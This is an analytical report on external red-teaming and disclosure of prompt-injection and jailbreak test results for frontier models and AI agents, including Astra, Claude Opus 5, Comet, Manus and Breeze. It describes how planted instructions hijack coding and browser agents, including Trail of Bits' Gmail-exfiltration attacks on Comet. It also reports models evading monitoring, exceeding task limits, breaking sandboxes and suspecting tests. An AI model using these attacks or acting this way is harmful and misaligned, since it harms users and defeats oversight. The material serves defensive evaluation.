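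The four firms looked for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to provide help its developer has forbidden. None found one that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. This result is hard to weigh because OpenAI set the criteria and the card doesn't give the firms' names or the length of their work. OpenAI's internal red-teamers, who could also read Astra's chain-of-thought and the safeguard policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help write attack code, and OpenAI then added countermeasures. Outsiders with the same access might have found those jailbreaks too.

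AISI took six hours to find a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, a method that works across many forbidden requests, but it could not verify the final safeguards. Testers need a second round because they have to attack the repaired version to learn whether the repair works. Six hours was in line with earlier progress. In December 2025, the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described a rise in the time needed to find such jailbreaks, from minutes to several hours between model generations, though AISI could still bypass every system it had tested.

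GPT-5.5 had already completed a simulated 32-step network intrusion in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

### What OpenAI changed, and who decided

OpenAI strengthened Astra before launch, but its documents rarely connect a change to an outside finding. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* credits new training methods for raising the refusal rate on the company's cyber jailbreak tests from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. OpenAI also added a monitor for agents that go beyond their instructions, which it attributes to its experience using Astra internally. Irregular is reporting the flaws that Astra found to the makers of the affected products, but this does not change Astra itself.

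The card records no change to the model or its default instructions in response to AISI's supply-chain findings. AISI also reported that the channel customers use to access Astra often failed to return summaries of its reasoning, with up to 80% missing in long simulated cyber runs. Customers who rely on these summaries to supervise an agent cannot learn from the card whether OpenAI has fixed this fault.

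The clearest example of a finding that led to a fix came after Astra's launch. On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra and have their own cloud computer and browser. Red-teamers inside and outside the company found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information and asked users for confirmation. OpenAI changed its confirmation rules and retested some of the scenarios. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities unfixed, reasoning that attackers would need a lot of preparation to exploit them.

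OpenAI released Astra with known weaknesses. Besides the prompt injections and AISI's simulated attacks, tests by OpenAI and AISI indicated that Astra is better able than its predecessor to avoid monitoring, although AISI did not test whether it does so successfully. OpenAI responds that Astra respects restrictions better overall and that several layers of safeguards surround it. AISI agrees that the standard safeguards are designed to block the attacks it saw, but adds that sandboxing and monitoring may also be necessary. OpenAI's new monitor runs at the same time as the agent, so some harm can occur before the monitor intervenes.

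The card gives no outside tester the power to stop or delay the release. OpenAI's staff wrote an internal report on the safeguards, the company's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, and its leadership decided. The public received a summary. A tester who disagreed could have objected privately, refused further work, or published with permission. In the *Safety overview*, which has seven main points, the only outside work OpenAI mentions is "external jailbreak testing".

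The contract excerpts that OpenAI released in 2025 count unreleased "versions and snapshots" as non-public models. Outside assessors often test such versions, for instance a near-final one or one trained to answer every request. If OpenAI never releases the version they tested, the results can stay confidential even after the launch unless the company approves their publication. AISI may have different terms, since it is a government body and the excerpts concern suppliers.

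### Short tests and changing versions

Apollo had only three days to test Astra, which OpenAI considers capable of attacking well-protected systems. AISI said that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. Outside testers also had little time with o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025.

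OpenAI tested the model internally on a much larger scale. It estimates that one portion of its automated red-teaming used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a chip for running AI models, counting only the computation by the model under attack. An outside group is unlikely to match that in a few days. Outside testers can contribute different ideas about what to test, as AISI did, but they need time to develop those ideas and check the results.

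The card does not date the outside tests, so it is unclear whether any took place before OpenAI's employees began using Astra. OpenAI required alignment tests before internal use and initially restricted access, then made Astra more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The card names no outside tester in that process.

It is also unclear whether outsiders tested the version that customers received. Apollo had a version that OpenAI calls "near-final" and "representative", but readers cannot independently check whether it was representative. The same issue arose in December, when AISI reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, had also beaten Zero Energy. According to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public one had tighter safeguards. This is a fair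 point about misuse by customers, but any difference between versions that makes a bad result less informative also makes a good result less informative.

On 22 September, 19 days after releasing Astra, OpenAI released two smaller, cheaper models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and added them to the Astra card. It rates both as "High" for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. OpenAI invited many outsiders to test Astra, its most capable model, but for Sol and Luna it reports only its own tests.

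Dots are an example of the configuration drift that Brundage and colleagues warn about. OpenAI tested whether they stayed within each task's limits while working through a series of tasks. Moderate breaches occurred in 8.6% of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% when there were ten. The outside testers could not have seen this in their early September results for Astra, because they had not tested it in that scaffold.

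### Which parts were an audit

OpenAI divides outside work into independent evaluation, review of methods and expert probing. In an independent evaluation, outside teams apply their own methods to the model. The work of AISI, Irregular, Apollo and SecureBio on Astra fits this description, and Gray Swan's benchmark is close to it. Red-teaming by the four firms fits none of the three categories.

Expert probing means specialists try the model on tasks from their own field and answer survey questions about it. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI had biology experts work through their own scenarios with a version trained never to refuse, then score how much it would help a novice. The Astra card describes a survey of 14 outside experts on where to set the danger thresholds for some biology tests, and a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders. These people helped shape the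 tests, but the card does not describe them trying Astra.

OpenAI also showed its biological threat scenarios to selected outsiders for feedback and validation. The card mentions no similar review of its cybersecurity methods, even though cybersecurity is where Astra crossed the Critical threshold and where OpenAI's internal experts produced the strongest evidence.

None of this amounts to an audit. The independent evaluators had non-public access, but they examined the model and not the company's conduct. Reviews of methods come closest to an audit, but even the gpt-oss review verified only one claim and did not cover how OpenAI made its release decision.

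OpenAI states that it paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards, and that it monitors all of Astra's internal activity involving tools. An auditor of the release could have checked both statements against the company's logs, and asked what the Safety Advisory Group knew about AISI's findings when it made its recommendation.

Together, the testers had much of the technical access that Brundage and colleagues require for AAL-1, the lowest level on their scale. But this access was divided among nine organisations, and the card names no outsider who saw all the evidence. It also mentions no staff interviews and no outside review of the release decision.

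## Claude Opus 5 and Claude Code: outside tests of prompt injection

On 24 July 2026, six weeks before Astra, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, one of the models that can run its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports successful prompt injections both by attempt and by scenario, so readers can tell whether the successes come from a few weak spots or whether almost any task might fail if an attacker keeps trying. Anthropic ran most of the card's evaluations itself, but outsiders contributed to several of the injection tests.

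### How a planted instruction becomes a command

An attacker could, for example, target the agent that is fixing the faulty report page without having access to the programmer's machine. The attacker only needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. The text could be in a repository file, such as the notes that come with a borrowed library. It could be in an issue, which is a bug report that anyone can file on many public projects. It could also be in a tool's output, such as a web page the agent fetches or a message that a program prints when it runs.

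A programmer might ask the agent to fix a bug described in an issue where an attacker has written that the repair requires an extra command. If the model follows the attacker's text, it requests that command. Depending on the permissions, the scaffold either runs the command immediately or first asks the programmer, who may approve it because it looks like the dozens of harmless requests before it.

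Either way, the command runs with the programmer's permissions, and the operating system cannot detect that it originated with a stranger. It can read any file the programmer can read, including saved passwords, and send the contents to any destination the sandbox allows. The agent may then finish the repair it was asked to make and report success.

Anthropic considers prompt injection attacks most dangerous when a model can both see private data and take actions, as most coding agents can. The attacks also scale well, since one text planted on a public page can compromise any agent that reads it.

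Anthropic has added two defences around the model. Probes inspect what a tool returns and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. A classifier checks the model's outgoing tool calls and blocks dangerous ones. Some products offer both together as "auto mode". Results given in the card as "without safeguards" come from tests with both defences off, where the model has to resist the attack by itself.

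### The Gray Swan benchmark

The AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code relied on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Anthropic has since retired that benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. Its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, comes from Gray Swan, AISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and "other model developers". The word "other" suggests that Anthropic was a partner too.

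The benchmark grew out of a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models in 41 scenarios. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, including some against every model. Most of the researchers work at Gray Swan, and two work at Meta.

For the benchmark, participants attacked frontier models in 28 new scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tool use. They tried to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money. Anthropic reports results for 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they worked well across several models.

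A single prompt injection attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For its predecessor, Opus 4.8, the rates were 0.5% and 5.5%. An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without the extra safeguards but tested its rivals' models through their public channels, which may have included safeguards, so the setup did not favour Claude in that respect.

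Failure rates depend a good deal on the choice of attacks. OpenAI's card for Astra used a different set of Gray Swan attacks and reported a 27.0% failure rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, seven points higher than in the test of Opus 5. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are therefore not directly comparable. Opus 5 is probably the more resistant of the two, since its rate was a tenth of Sol's in one card and Astra's was about a third of Sol's in the other.

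Anthropic warns in the same chapter that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Selecting attacks that transfer between models also leaves out those that exploit weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

### Coding, computer use and browsing

Anthropic tested against attackers who adapt by using Shade, a Gray Swan tool whose automated attackers improve with practice. In the coding test, Shade practised on earlier models and then attacked Opus 5 in the same 40 scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In the computer-use test, it trained directly on the 14 test cases. For browsing, Anthropic built 129 environments with attacks by professional red-teamers and allowed ten attempts at each. It ran the model inside Claude Cowork, another of its agents.

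The table shows the results with extended thinking, a setting in which the model reasons before it acts. Each cell gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Setting | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 5, no safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 (probes) |
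| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 (probes) |
| Browsing | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 (auto mode) |

Opus 5 is much more resistant than Opus 4.8 in every row, but it is not Anthropic's most resistant model in every setting. In coding, attacks on the cheaper Sonnet 5 succeeded in only 0.31% of attempts and 7 scenarios. Buyers also can't assume that a more capable model is harder to hijack. In browsing without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 0.93% of attempts against Sonnet 5 and 29.7% against the more capable Mythos 5.

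The browsing result, no failures in 129 environments, attracted the most attention. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasted it with OpenAI's admission that the problem may never be fully solved. The headline gives Opus 5 too much credit, because most of the protection seems to come from auto mode. With auto mode on, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 also had no failures, and Opus 4.8 had failed in only one environment. The result is also statistically compatible with failures in up to about 2% of similar environments.

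For coding, Anthropic reports results with the probes but not with the full auto mode. The probes cut the success rate against Opus 5 by about two-thirds but made almost no difference for Mythos 5. Its rate went from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11. These numbers are small, but they are a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's argument that an attack has to defeat each layer independently, because some attacks that work against the model may also be good at evading the probes.

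It is also unclear how closely the coding test matches Claude Code, because Anthropic describes "coding environments" without naming the scaffold. For the browsing test, it specifies Cowork.

### From 15 attempts to 100

The chance of a successful attack over more than 15 attempts depends on how the successes are spread across scenarios. If every attempt has the same chance *p* of success, whatever the scenario, all 15 attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^15. Setting this equal to 0.98 gives a *p* of about 0.13%, and the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98^(100/15), or about 13%. If instead attacks always succeed in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the figure stays at 2.0% however many attempts the attacker makes.

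The Gray Swan results rule out the strict form of the second reading, under which one attempt would succeed as often as 15. The card reports a tenfold rise, from 0.2% for one attempt to 2.0% for 15. The results fit better if each attempt has the same chance of success, but 15 attempts should then succeed 3.0% of the time. Rounding explains only part of the gap, since even 0.15% per attempt would produce 2.2%. The gap is much wider for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose 3.1% rate for a single attempt should grow to 38% over 15 attempts but reaches only 20.0%.

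The scenario counts show that the failures cluster:

- In coding, about 45 of 8,000 attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, they would have hit about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they hit 13. Within those 13, roughly 1.7% of attempts succeeded.
- In computer use, all of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario, where equal chances would predict about nine. That scenario gave way in some 7.5% of attempts.
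- In browsing, the successes fell in 11 environments instead of about 40, and within those 11 about 43% of attempts worked.

The data fall between the two readings, and how close they come to each depends on the setting. In browsing, the weak spots are fairly close to fixed, and a few attempts reveal most of them. In coding, about 98 in 100 attempts fail even in the weak scenarios, so repeated attempts improve an attacker's chances.

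Anthropic gives no such breakdown for the Gray Swan benchmark. If each scenario has its own fixed chance of failure, the attack success rate for 100 attempts is between 2.0% and 13%, and it reaches 13% only if those chances are all equal. Older data suggest that the true rate is well below 13%. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates from an earlier Gray Swan test of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If every scenario in that test had been equally likely to fail, a rate of 33.6% for ten attempts would have meant 98% for 100. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could exceed 13%.

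Anthropic considers its adaptive tests deliberately generous to the attacker, since real attackers don't know their target's setup and risk detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for an attack on a particular company but less reassuring for a product on general sale, because an attacker can buy a subscription and practice privately.

Clustering also gives no protection against an attack on everyone at once. If 10,000 agents each read a planted text that has an average 0.2% chance of success, about 20 will obey it, whether the weakness is spread evenly across tasks or confined to a few kinds. This assumes that the agents' tasks resemble the benchmark's and that no other safeguard stops the attack.

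### When the user is the attacker

Anthropic separately tests how Claude Code responds to users who ask it to do harm. It wrote 61 malicious requests, such as for malware or software that monitors someone without consent, and 61 legitimate requests that sound alarming, such as analysing the results of a penetration test. It ran each request ten times with Claude Code's standard tools and system prompt. Opus 5 refused 89.00% of the malicious runs, failing to refuse about 67 of 610, and helped with 99.82% of the legitimate ones.

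Refusing more often can make a model less useful. Sonnet 5 refused 92.37% of the malicious runs but helped with only 91.55% of the legitimate ones. Anthropic called its results mixed in the model's card in June. In a separate test of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, Opus 5 refused 93.75%, up from 81.70% for Opus 4.8.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Claude Opus 5.5, which appeared on 22 September, reports that the model helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other in the comparison and refused malicious requests least often. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that the small Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful computer-use requests, more than Opus 5.5 did. If this is the test Anthropic used in July, the refusal rate fell by at least 11 percentage points from Opus 5 to Opus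 5.5.

Opus 5.5 resisted prompt injection at least as well as Opus 5 in every evaluation that Anthropic reports, although Anthropic also warns in the system card that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in some cases. Haiku 5.5 did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Most of Haiku 5.5's remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, which is another sign that failures cluster by type of task.

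Anthropic has also strengthened the software around the model. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) describes an open-source sandbox and a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Because the sandbox's code is public, a customer's security team can look for leaks without Anthropic's permission, which it can't do with the model.

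### Four degrees of independence

An "external" test can be one that an outsider designed, ran, interpreted or published. An outside designer may think of attacks that the developer missed, but if the developer runs the test, it still chooses the model version, the settings and when to stop. An outsider who interprets the results can object to a flattering summary, but the public will learn of the objection only if the outsider can publish it.

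| Anthropic's test | Who designed it | Who ran it on Opus 5 | Who interpreted and published it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | Gray Swan, two government institutes and AI developers | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Shade, coding and computer use | Gray Swan made the attack tool; the scenarios' author is not named | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Browsing | Anthropic, with attacks by red-teamers whose employer is not named | Anthropic | Anthropic |
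| Malicious use of Claude Code and of computers | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Live bug bounty | Not stated | Nobody yet; outside participants attacked earlier models | No results at release |

The injection tests of Opus 5 therefore reach the first degree at most. The bug bounty would have added the second, because outsiders attacked Anthropic's newest model directly in earlier rounds. But when Anthropic released Opus 5, it wrote that this bounty was "still being set up" and promised to add the results later, so the bounty cannot count as a test before release.

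Outsiders ran other tests of Opus 5. AISI tested the model on simulated networks and ran its own alignment tests, and Anthropic published the results in the card. Anthropic brought in more testers for later models. Its *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names METR and Frontier Design among those that tested Opus 5.5 before release. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists METR, Frontier Design and AISI as testers of the models Anthropic released in November.

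More outside testers would not solve every problem. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model Fable 5.2 said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested, and Anthropic accepts that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Evaluations designed by outsiders can also be flawed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) traces four incidents to evaluations built by a single partner.

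Anthropic relies most on its own judgment when interpreting the results. The programmer Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny calling Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet". The Gray Swan results and the comparison with Opus 4.8 support this claim, but Sonnet 5 did better in the coding and browsing tests, which an outside reader of the same tables might have reported first.

Anthropic commissioned one review of its interpretation, from Mythos 5. It gave the model a near-final draft of the card's alignment chapter and access to many internal Slack channels, and asked whether the draft left out anything important. The review found the draft honest but identified two main shortfalls, including the lack of any discussion of how Opus 5 behaves when it directs other agents. Anthropic revised the text in response. This is an auditor's task, and there is no record of an outsider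 doing it for this card. Because Mythos 5 is Anthropic's own product, the review was not independent, even if it was useful as a check for mistakes.

### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's test of Astra was slightly more independent than Anthropic's test of Opus 5 because Gray Swan itself carried out the attacks, though OpenAI published the results in its own card. OpenAI gave a single overall rate for the Gray Swan attacks, whereas Anthropic's tables for its other tests show how many scenarios failed. Anthropic's less independent tests are arguably more informative about how an attack would go in practice.

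Google has named its outside testers but published fewer figures than Anthropic. In an early 2026 comparison of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, VentureBeat listed AISI, Apollo Research and the security firms Vaultis and Dreadnode as third-party red-teamers for Google's Gemini 3. It credited OpenAI with more than 400 external testers, and presented Anthropic as the only one of the three that publishes numbers on prompt injection. A long list of testers shows that outsiders had access, but not how often their attacks succeeded or whether any of them tried to hijack a coding agent.

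In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, succeeded 8.5% of the time, the highest rate of the 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 0.5%. Gray Swan and its co-authors designed the contest, ran it, interpreted the results and published them, so this evidence reaches all four degrees. The evidence has limits, since Meta competes with Google and Gray Swan sells testing to AI developers. The contest tested models in Gray Swan's scenarios, so it provides no rate for Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI.

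## Manus, Perplexity Comet and HubSpot Breeze: agents with few or no published test findings

In 2025, the makers of three well-known agents published even less about outside testing than Google, which has named the outsiders who tested its models. Manus runs commands on a hosted computer. Perplexity's Comet operates a web browser that may already be logged in to the user's email and other accounts. HubSpot's Breeze reads and changes a business's customer records. Only Manus runs code in the strict sense, but an attacker who hijacks a browser or a customer database can also do direct damage.

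### Manus: one safety field out of eight

*Manus Agent Security Risks*, by Adversa AI, a company that sells AI security, describes how Manus works. Each task gets its own virtual machine, on which the agent has full administrator rights, a terminal and unrestricted internet access. Users can also connect Manus to accounts such as Gmail, Google Drive, GitHub and the payment service Stripe. Separate machines limit the harm a bad command can do to other tasks, but they don't protect against harmful emails sent through Gmail or payments made through Stripe, because those actions are meant to take effect outside the virtual machine.

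Staufer and colleagues found information for only one of the eight safety fields for Manus, which tied it with an agent from Moonshot AI for last place. That field seems to be the one for known incidents, since their paper also lists Manus among the eight agents with security incidents or reported concerns. If so, they found no information about guardrails, sandboxing or any kind of testing for Manus as of the end of 2025.

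Adversa AI reports that independent researchers have since used prompt injection to take full control of the agent's sandbox and extract data, without the user clicking on anything. This supplies some of the missing evidence about the agent itself. But the researchers attacked a product already on sale, so their work does not count as testing before release. It also shows only that particular attacks succeeded, not how often such attacks fail.

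### Comet: a test that stayed private for ten months

Comet is among the most autonomous agents in the AI Agent Index. Once the user sends a request, it works by itself and the user cannot easily intervene. Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside test of Comet, and no containment beyond defences against prompt injection. In a press release on 20 February 2026, the University of Cambridge called Comet one of the highest-risk and least transparent browser agents.

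On the same day, the security firm Trail of Bits revealed that it had tested Comet before the launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes the work, which Perplexity commissioned and which was under way in April 2025. The testers first mapped where data could flow between the user's machine, which holds cookies and browsing history, and Perplexity's servers, which run the agent's sessions. The agent's tools for fetching pages and controlling the browser connect the two. The testers then built five attacks on those connections, all of which sent the user's Gmail messages to an attacker's server after the user had asked only for a summary of a web page.

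In one attack, the attacker falsely stated on the page that its text was split into three fragments and gave an address for each. The first address redirected to Gmail, so the agent collected the user's emails as if they were part of the article. The attacker's instructions were then to combine the fragments by adding the collected text to another address and visiting it. When the agent did this, the attacker's server received the emails.

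Another attack used a fake CAPTCHA, a check meant to tell people from programs, and a promise that the site would discard the data immediately. A third sent the emails to a "security validator", which reported 98% confidence that the content was safe. Oddly, a fake system warning worked when it contained spelling mistakes, which the testers had made by accident. When they corrected the spelling, the agent recognised the warning as fraudulent and ignored it.

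Perplexity's head of security, Kyle Polley, says in the post that the work helped his company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Trail of Bits does not describe a retest, so the only evidence that the gaps were closed is Perplexity's own statement.

Comet launched in July 2025, and researchers soon reported more flaws of the same general kind. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, described how Comet could be made to follow instructions in the text of a web page. They work for Brave, which makes a competing browser and was building a similar assistant. PPC Land, a marketing news site, dates Brave's disclosure to 20 August and reports that attackers could have stolen account credentials and one-time passwords by hiding text in a page, for example in white on a white background. In October, the security company LayerX showed that a single malicious link could give an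 attacker access to applications connected to Comet, according to Security Boulevard's *Report Details Security Weakness in Comet AI Browser from Perplexity* (2025).

These reports suggest that fixing five demonstrated attacks left a good part of the underlying weakness in place. Perplexity may still have fixed what the April test found, since the attack with the spelling mistakes shows that an agent can reject one wording and obey another that differs by a few letters.

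Comet had been tested, but the AI Agent Index's entry of "none found" was accurate because nobody had published the test by the cut-off date of 31 December 2025. Perplexity could have told the Index team about the test when the team asked companies for corrections that month, but the paper includes no such information.

Comet now has more independent evidence than Claude Code, because Trail of Bits designed, ran and published the Comet test, whereas Anthropic ran the injection tests of Opus 5 itself. However, Anthropic published success rates and the Comet post has none, so readers cannot tell whether the fake CAPTCHA worked every time or once in fifty attempts.

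### Breeze: a report behind a confidentiality agreement

HubSpot's customers use Breeze to set up agents that answer support questions, research sales prospects or update records. The agents ask for approval by default, but those that start automatically, such as when a record changes, can run without it. According to Adversa AI's *HubSpot Breeze Agent Security Risks*, Breeze agents have no terminal and cannot run arbitrary code, but they can browse the web, send emails and reach outside services that an administrator has connected.

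Staufer and colleagues could find no method or results for PacketLabs' penetration test, but HubSpot did have a document with some of this information. In autumn 2025, HubSpot announced on its *Trust Center*, its web page for security documents, a summary of an outside penetration test of its web application, "including the LLMs [large language models] that power HubSpot's AI features". The announcement for the previous year's test had not mentioned AI models. HubSpot says the 2025 summary gives the scope, methods, key findings and information about fixes.

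Customers can read the report, and others can apply for access if they first accept a non-disclosure agreement. Such agreements normally let a prospective buyer read a report but not quote it, so a survey based on public material could hardly have used this one. It is also unclear how much of the test concerned agents. Testing the language models behind a feature does not necessarily show whether an agent with permission to send emails will follow instructions in a stranger's message.

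Packetlabs, the tester, has published a case study of its work for HubSpot that never mentions Breeze. It describes an "assumed breach" test, in which testers start as if an attacker were already inside the company, and gives the aims as protecting customer data and controlling staff access. The case study may describe a different test from the one in the 2025 summary.

Adversa AI gives what looks like the missing result, reporting that PacketLabs found a low overall risk but that HubSpot had not fully fixed prompt injection. In one place it credits this claim to the AI Agent Index, whose paper says the results are unavailable, and in another to HubSpot's descriptions of its AI models. If the claim is accurate, customers should know about it before letting Breeze act without approval. But it isn't strong enough to rely on, because it is second-hand and Adversa AI credits two different sources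 for it.

HubSpot's public material is much less specific. *Breeze Agents* describes 14 agents and lists the same three security frameworks for each, whether the agent suggests blog topics or contacts sales prospects. One of the three is a well-known list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. The entries for these two agents include no test results.

### What the certificates examine

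HubSpot, like many business-software companies, relies heavily on certificates and similar reports. The ones that buyers of agents are most likely to see cover quite different things.

| Certificate or report | What the assessor examines | Does the assessor need evidence of attacks on the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether a company's security controls worked over a set period | No |
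| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether the company has a working system for managing its use and development of AI | No |
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards, policies and test results for a particular agent | Yes, from outside testers |

For a SOC 2 report, an accountancy firm checks a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The auditor might check that the company closed the accounts of a sample of former employees, or that someone reviewed each change to the code. HubSpot states that its report covers security, availability and confidentiality, and that a shorter SOC 3 report summarises it. The 2025 edition covers the year to 30 April 2025 and includes Breeze. The 2024 edition left out ChatSpot, an earlier HubSpot chat product, so a buyer needs to check which products a report covers.

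The April attacks on Comet show why a SOC 2 report gives little assurance about prompt injection. The agent opened Gmail in the user's session, with the user's rights, and sent the contents away. Nobody had to steal a password or break into a server, so every control over employee accounts and code changes could have worked perfectly. An auditor may accept a penetration test as evidence for one of the controls, but the SOC 2 criteria do not require anyone to plant hostile instructions for an agent to read.

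ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how organisations manage AI. The certifier checks that the company has assigned responsibilities, assessed the risks and effects of its AI systems, and corrected problems it found. The standard is more relevant here than SOC 2, because a company that follows it should at least have considered prompt injection. But the company decides which tests its risks require. The certificate covers the management system rather than the agent, so an agent can still be vulnerable to an attack that its maker has identified, recorded and assigned to someone.

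The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also offers insurance for AI agents, introduced AIUC-1 in 2025 specifically for agents. It combines a review of safeguards and policies with adversarial testing by outsiders, who repeat the tests while the certificate is in force. Of the three, only AIUC-1 requires testers to attack the agent. The certificate shows only that the agent passed, so buyers who want to know which attacks worked need the full report. The company has a reason to look for faults because they lead to insurance claims, but it also earns money by attracting more clients.

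### Why tests of the model miss the agent

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model can point to the tests of that model. In a University of Cambridge press release, Leon Staufer complains that many developers "tick the AI safety box by focusing on the large language model underneath". The model's resistance to attack matters, but the agent's maker still decides what the model can reach and what happens when it makes a mistake.

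In the fragments attack on Comet, the model saw an ordinary-looking web address and asked the browser to open it. The browser followed the redirect to Gmail and sent the cookies that kept the user logged in. If Perplexity's software had refused to follow redirects from an unknown site to a private account, the attack would have failed even with the same model. A company that tests the model without this browser can't test how it handles the redirect.

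Willison describes an even simpler case from June 2026, in which attackers took over accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address. They needed almost no trickery because Meta had let the bot complete the whole account-recovery process. The product would have been just as unsafe even if the underlying model had scored perfectly on a test of resistance to manipulation.

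The model's developer, HubSpot and the customer each control parts of Breeze, and the model itself can also change. Staufer and colleagues recorded that Breeze supported only OpenAI models, while Adversa AI lists both GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A test of Breeze with one of these models may be of little use for predicting how it behaves with the other, even if HubSpot has changed nothing else.

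OpenAI can coordinate these parts for ChatGPT Agent because it trains the model, writes the scaffold and runs the virtual computer. Most makers of agents can't, but they can document the part they control. The software company Red Hat has published a system card for its "Ask Red Hat" chatbot that describes how the company built the product as well as which model it used. A company that builds an agent on another company's model can do the same, and add the results of attacks on its own tools.

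### What silence can mean

If no outside tests of a product have been published, there may have been none. Its maker may also have commissioned a test and kept it private, as Perplexity did until February 2026, or may rely on outside tests of the underlying model. Some companies disclose only that a test took place. Salesforce offers documents confirming that outsiders have tested its products, including its agent builder Agentforce, but its *External Security Assessments* states that such a document "does not contain details of any vulnerabilities or findings".

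How much a buyer can infer from a vendor's silence depends on how many vendors test and how many of those publish. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 40 out of 100 vendors have outsiders test their agents, and half of those publish the results. Of the 80 vendors that publish nothing, 20 tested and 60 didn't, so the probability that a silent vendor has tested is 25%. In general, if a share *t* of vendors test and a share *p* of those publish, the probability is *t*(1 − *p*) / (1 − *tp*).

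Before the buyer looked for results, the probability that the vendor had tested was 40%. Finding none lowers it by 15 percentage points to 25%, which is a real change but far from proof that the vendor did not test. The lack of published results is stronger evidence when most vendors that test also publish. If 90% of them publish, the probability that a vendor with no published results has tested is only about 6%. If 10% publish, it is 37.5%, barely below the original 40%.

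Suppose also that 45 of the 60 vendors without a test of their agent use a model that outsiders have tested. Then 25% of the 80 silent vendors have a private test of the agent, 56% have only a test of the model, and 19% have neither. A buyer cannot tell from the outside which group a vendor belongs to.

The calculation so far assumes that the results don't affect the decision to publish, which is generous to silent vendors. Suppose instead that half of the 40 tests find serious flaws, and that 16 of the 20 vendors with good results publish but only 4 of the 20 with bad results do. There are still 20 publications, and the probability that a silent vendor has tested is still 25%. But 16 of the 20 unpublished tests found serious flaws, so a silent vendor is four times as likely to have an unpublished bad result (20%) as an unpublished good one (5%).

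### Who loses when findings stay private

Buyers cannot compare Manus, Comet and Breeze because the available evidence differs for each product. Comet has demonstrations without success rates, Breeze has a summary behind a confidentiality agreement, and Manus has results from attacks by independent researchers. Scores from security companies are no substitute for attacking the products under the same conditions. Adversa AI gives Breeze's defences 8 points out of 15 and those of Manus 2, but its method gives credit for safeguards that a maker has documented, so a company can improve its score by writing more documentation. The Breeze profile also gives the overall risk score as 4.01 in one place and 2.93 in another.

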